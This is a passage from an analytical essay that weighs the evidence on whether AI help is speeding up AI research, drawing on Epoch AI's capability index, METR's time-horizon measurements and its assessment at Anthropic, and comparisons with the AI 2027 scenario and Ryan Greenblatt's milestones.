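|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.05 | 14.7 | 3.8 months |
| 1.5 | 1.25 | 17.5 | 3.2 months |
| 2 | 1.5 | 21 | 2.7 months |
| 3 | 2 | 28 | 2 months |

At a multiplier of 1.5, the best model would score 3.5 points higher after a year than it would have otherwise. Epoch AI's 90% interval for a single model, OpenAI's o3, is 3.2 points wide. Progress is also uneven. OpenAI's o1 scored six points more than o1-mini, which came out three months earlier, a gain that would take about five months at the recent rate.

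Time horizons are even noisier. A year at a multiplier of 1.5 would make the horizon about 1.7 times as long as it would otherwise have been. According to Understanding AI, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, a 13-fold range.

A multiplier of 3 should show up within a year, but one of 1.5 could easily go unnoticed. A steady trend also doesn't rule out help from AI, because diminishing returns could be offsetting it.

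*General capability*, an essay on measuring AI, compares the index to IQ, where the statistical model determines the size of each point and equal steps aren't necessarily equal gains in ability. If the rate of progress on the index has doubled, scores are rising by twice as many points a year, but ability isn't necessarily improving twice as fast.

### The acceleration of 2024

Both series sped up in 2024. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Epoch AI warns that its values for models from before 2023 are very uncertain. The rise since April 2024 has been nearly linear, at 14 or 15 points a year up to September 2026.

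METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months over six years. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January 2026 revision of that work, METR had already suspected a faster pace in 2024 but had only six data points for it. The revision added longer tasks, removed flawed ones, and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, though later estimates were closer to four months.

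The size of this acceleration depends on the comparison. If the horizon's doubling time fell from seven months to 89 days, progress became more than twice as fast. If it fell to four months, progress became 1.75 times as fast. Epoch AI compared the horizon's growth before and after October 2024 and found an acceleration of only 40%.

METR can no longer settle the question by testing newer models on the same tasks, because it considers measurements of time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current task suite. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still describes the relevant abilities as getting harder to measure.

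### Why progress sped up in 2024

Reinforcement learning is the leading explanation for the acceleration. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. The gains are concentrated in reasoning models, as we would expect if this method caused the acceleration. Epoch's index rises by 14 points a year for the best reasoning models and by 6 for models without reasoning. The timing also roughly fits. The estimated break in April is a few months before the release, but the data are too noisy to date it that precisely, and METR's series breaks in October.

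Faster growth in computing power could also have raised the pace. Companies were already using more of it every year, so steady growth would only have continued the old trend. If faster growth in compute explains the break, models without reasoning should also have improved faster. Their slower improvement is only weak evidence against this, because companies were putting their best work into reasoning models. The two explanations also overlap, since reinforcement learning needs a lot of computing power.

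AI help with research fits the timing of the speedup poorly. To make overall progress 1.9 times as fast, it would have had to make algorithmic progress 2.8 times as fast in 2024. Jurkovic's highest estimate for the tools of 2022 to 2024 was 1.3 times, which would have made overall progress 15% faster. METR's first trial found that even the tools of early 2025 slowed experienced programmers.

Matheus Popst, a commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, estimated that the acceleration came at least 18 months before AI gave useful help. He doubted that AI had sped up any researcher at a leading company before models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-Codex, released in September 2025. He based this only on his own impressions, but the trial results are consistent with it.

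The trend also doesn't have the shape expected from a growing feedback loop, in which progress should keep getting faster. Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. For these, two separate straight lines predicted the omitted data better than any of the other curves, including one that steepens continuously.

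The test can't rule out that AI's help grew slowly after 2024. A multiplier that rose from 1.1 to 1.3 would increase the overall pace by about a tenth, too little to be visible in the trend. Epoch AI also acknowledges that its method tests for a single break, while a real acceleration might be gradual.

If reinforcement learning caused the acceleration, the faster pace may not last. Kokotajlo and later Popst raised this possibility because companies were scaling up expensive methods from a very small base. By September 2026, two years after the first reasoning models, the index's growth had not slowed.

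### The dispute over 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, claimed that AI progress had sped up drastically. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that he urged companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". The writer Ramez Naam replied that the rate of progress had not kept rising. Cunningham and colleagues took a middle position that month, finding that the feedback loops in AI research were getting stronger but were not yet self-sustaining.

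The strongest evidence for Amodei's view came two months later, from the eleven weeks METR spent inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) bases its main public measurement on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. On that index, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR also gave a broader estimate of a doubling for well-specified tasks, but was less sure about messier work.

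The figure of 1.9 depends on the method of analysis and on which models are included. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under other methods, and a figure of 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. To explain the figure of 1.4, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or that the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

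#### A jump or a faster trend

Much of the public evidence comes from one model family. Anthropic calculated that its best models had gained 13.6 points a year up to Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, equal to about five months of extra progress. Opus 4.7, released later, was only one point above it.

An unusually capable model raises the index once, but faster research should make every later model arrive sooner. Mowshowitz accepts that public models alone could be read as showing a single jump with Mythos and no change in pace afterwards. He argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out because they continue the steeper rise.

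dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a combination also fits well: a jump with Mythos, and then growth 1.63 times as fast as before. That is still a large acceleration. If AI caused all of it, the multiplier would be about 2.3. But with so few models, the data can't show clearly how much of the rise was a jump.

#### The same acceleration, a year later

A comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* raises a more serious objection to the idea that AI help caused the acceleration. The 2024 acceleration was mainly OpenAI's. Its models pulled ahead and set the pace for the industry, while Anthropic's trend hardly changed. Anthropic then sped up by roughly the same amount in late 2025 and took the lead. Each company sped up about twofold once, and the industry as a whole did not speed up fourfold. nostalgebraist therefore asks whether Anthropic simply got the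 benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI.

Revenue gives a similar illusion of acceleration. Growth in the combined revenue of leading AI companies sped up largely because Anthropic, which was already growing faster than OpenAI, became a bigger part of the total. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* shows that this total, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold.

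METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but that METR didn't think these factors could explain why it had lasted. The 80% share that METR attributes to AI is for October 2026, and METR accepts that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

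The length of the acceleration doesn't rule out nostalgebraist's explanation, because OpenAI's acceleration lasted well beyond a year and began before AI could have been much help. METR saw Anthropic's internal data on reinforcement learning, which might rule out the possibility that Anthropic got the same gain later, but outsiders can't check this because of Anthropic's redactions.

METR says its estimate might be too high, partly because the index favours tasks whose answers a computer can check. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. METR says the estimate might instead be too low, because some growth rates had risen further just before the report and the index has sometimes understated gains in practical usefulness.

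Later scores should show which explanation is right. If Anthropic was catching up on reinforcement learning, its scores should keep rising at the new rate or more slowly. If AI help is the main cause, and each better model helps more, the rate should rise again, and OpenAI should also speed up a second time, since it has strong coding agents too. The figure of 1.4 for all developers would fit a modest general acceleration, but it includes Anthropic's models, so it doesn't prove that other companies have sped up.

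In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Reaching it that soon would require each round of improvement to speed up the next by enough to overcome diminishing returns, which Cunningham and colleagues had not found. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the investigation.

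#### Benchmarks and real work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam objects that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do at work. Naam compares forecasts based on METR's horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. Real tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, and the ones AI can handle are much shorter. Naam also finds that, between June and October 2026, the 80% horizon for OpenAI's internal tasks grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict.

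A constant gap between the real-task and benchmark horizons would matter little for whether progress has sped up. If AI could always handle real tasks a tenth as long as benchmark tasks, both horizons would double equally often. The slower growth of the real-task horizon matters more to Naam's case, but the evidence for it covers only four months and one company. As agents improve, researchers may also give them harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement.

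Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic because the company hasn't published comparable figures, so his evidence and METR's come mostly from different companies. Both could be right if Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast on well-specified tasks while OpenAI's agents make slower progress on ordinary research work.

### Whether *AI 2027* was on schedule

The AI Futures Project graded progress in 2025 at about 65% of the pace in its scenario. Later grades were higher, at about 75%, or between 70% and 90%. At 65%, the events of one year in the scenario take about 18 months, and at 90% they take about 13 months.

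These grades compare real developments with the dates in the story. They don't test the progress multiplier, because nobody has measured it and the project could only compare one estimate with another. We can't infer the multiplier from the overall pace either. If AI gave no help with research and the scenario were right about everything else, progress in early 2026 would run at 1/1.25, or 80%, of the predicted pace. That is in the middle of the range from 70% to 90%, but a smaller increase in computing power or an overly optimistic benchmark forecast would produce the same grade.

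A smaller AI speedup than the scenario assumed can't be the main reason progress fell short in 2025. Even if the scenario had assumed a multiplier of 1.3 that year and AI had contributed nothing, progress would have run at 87% of the predicted pace. It ran at 65%, so most of the shortfall must have come from other errors.

Other forecasters did better on benchmarks for 2025. The AI Futures Project, Epoch AI and AI Digest analysed a survey of 421 people, most of them early in their careers, who expected rapid progress. According to Epoch AI, their median forecasts for the end of the year were close on several tests:

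| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The RE-Bench result matters most for *AI 2027*, because the benchmarks-and-gaps method starts when AI reaches 1.5 on that test. By the end of 2025, the score had risen from 0.6 to 1.13, a little over half of the way to 1.5. Gemini 3 Pro achieved the 1.13 on five of the seven tasks, and stronger models might have done better. Revenue was the big surprise, but it measures demand for AI and is weak evidence about the speed of research.

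#### The multiplier in late 2026

METR's report allows a rough comparison with the scenario's multipliers. Suppose AI accounts for 80% of Anthropic's acceleration and affects only algorithmic progress, which makes up half of the total.

| Overall acceleration | Part due to AI | Implied progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3, METR's low value | 1.24 | 1.5 |
| 1.4, all developers | 1.32 | 1.6 |
| 2, METR's central estimate | 1.8 | 2.6 |
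| 3, METR's high value | 2.6 | 4.2 |

The story's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and reaches 2, then 3, in January 2027. In October 2026, Anthropic was a few months ahead of the story on the central estimate, which agrees with Mowshowitz's reading, but several months behind on the low value. If nostalgebraist is right about reinforcement learning, AI's share could be well under 80% and the multiplier lower still.

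METR was told that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people and has so far made few contributions entirely on its own. The scenario predicted this kind of gain for this stage.

#### Greenblatt's milestones

Progress can also be compared with the schedule in Ryan Greenblatt's Redwood Research post on Anthropic's forecast for early 2027. Greenblatt compressed the *AI 2027* timeline from autumn 2025 onwards to about 60% of its length, to allow for an earlier finish and for his estimate that the real world was already about four months behind the scenario. The next table compares his milestones with what Anthropic's staff reported.

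| Date | Speed of research engineers | Tasks AI completes more often than not | Speed reported by Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 | about 1.5 hours | 1.25 in September |
| March 2026 | 1.8 | a day | about 4 |
| June 2026 | almost 3 | two weeks | about 6 in mid-2026 |
| September 2026 | about 5 | many months | about 12 in October |

On this timeline, AI would do all research engineering by December 2026 and all AI research by February 2027. Greenblatt instead expected progress to be three to four times slower. He thought that at the end of 2026 engineers would be about 1.75 times as fast and AI would complete tasks that take nearly a day.

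The staff reports indicate faster progress than the milestones do. Kwa's example of an eightfold coding uplift, which he based on the amount of code Anthropic merged in the second quarter of 2026, gives the reports some support.

AI seems well behind the forecast for the length of tasks it can do alone. The forecast had AI completing most two-week tasks by June, but OpenAI's agents still needed help with more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed. This comparison is across companies, and Anthropic hasn't published an equivalent figure, but better models at one company are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

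Greenblatt said in advance that if both kinds of milestone were met in June 2026, he would move his median date for full automation of AI research to around mid-2029 and give it about a 20% chance of happening before May 2027. Only the speed milestone has much evidence behind it, and it can be met without the other, since an agent that needs correcting can still save time. Greenblatt also estimated that making engineers ten times as fast might make AI progress only 70% faster.

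Mowshowitz recalls that Greenblatt had expected AI progress to speed up by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's central estimate of 2 for Anthropic is far above that range, but its low value of 1.3 is at the top of it.
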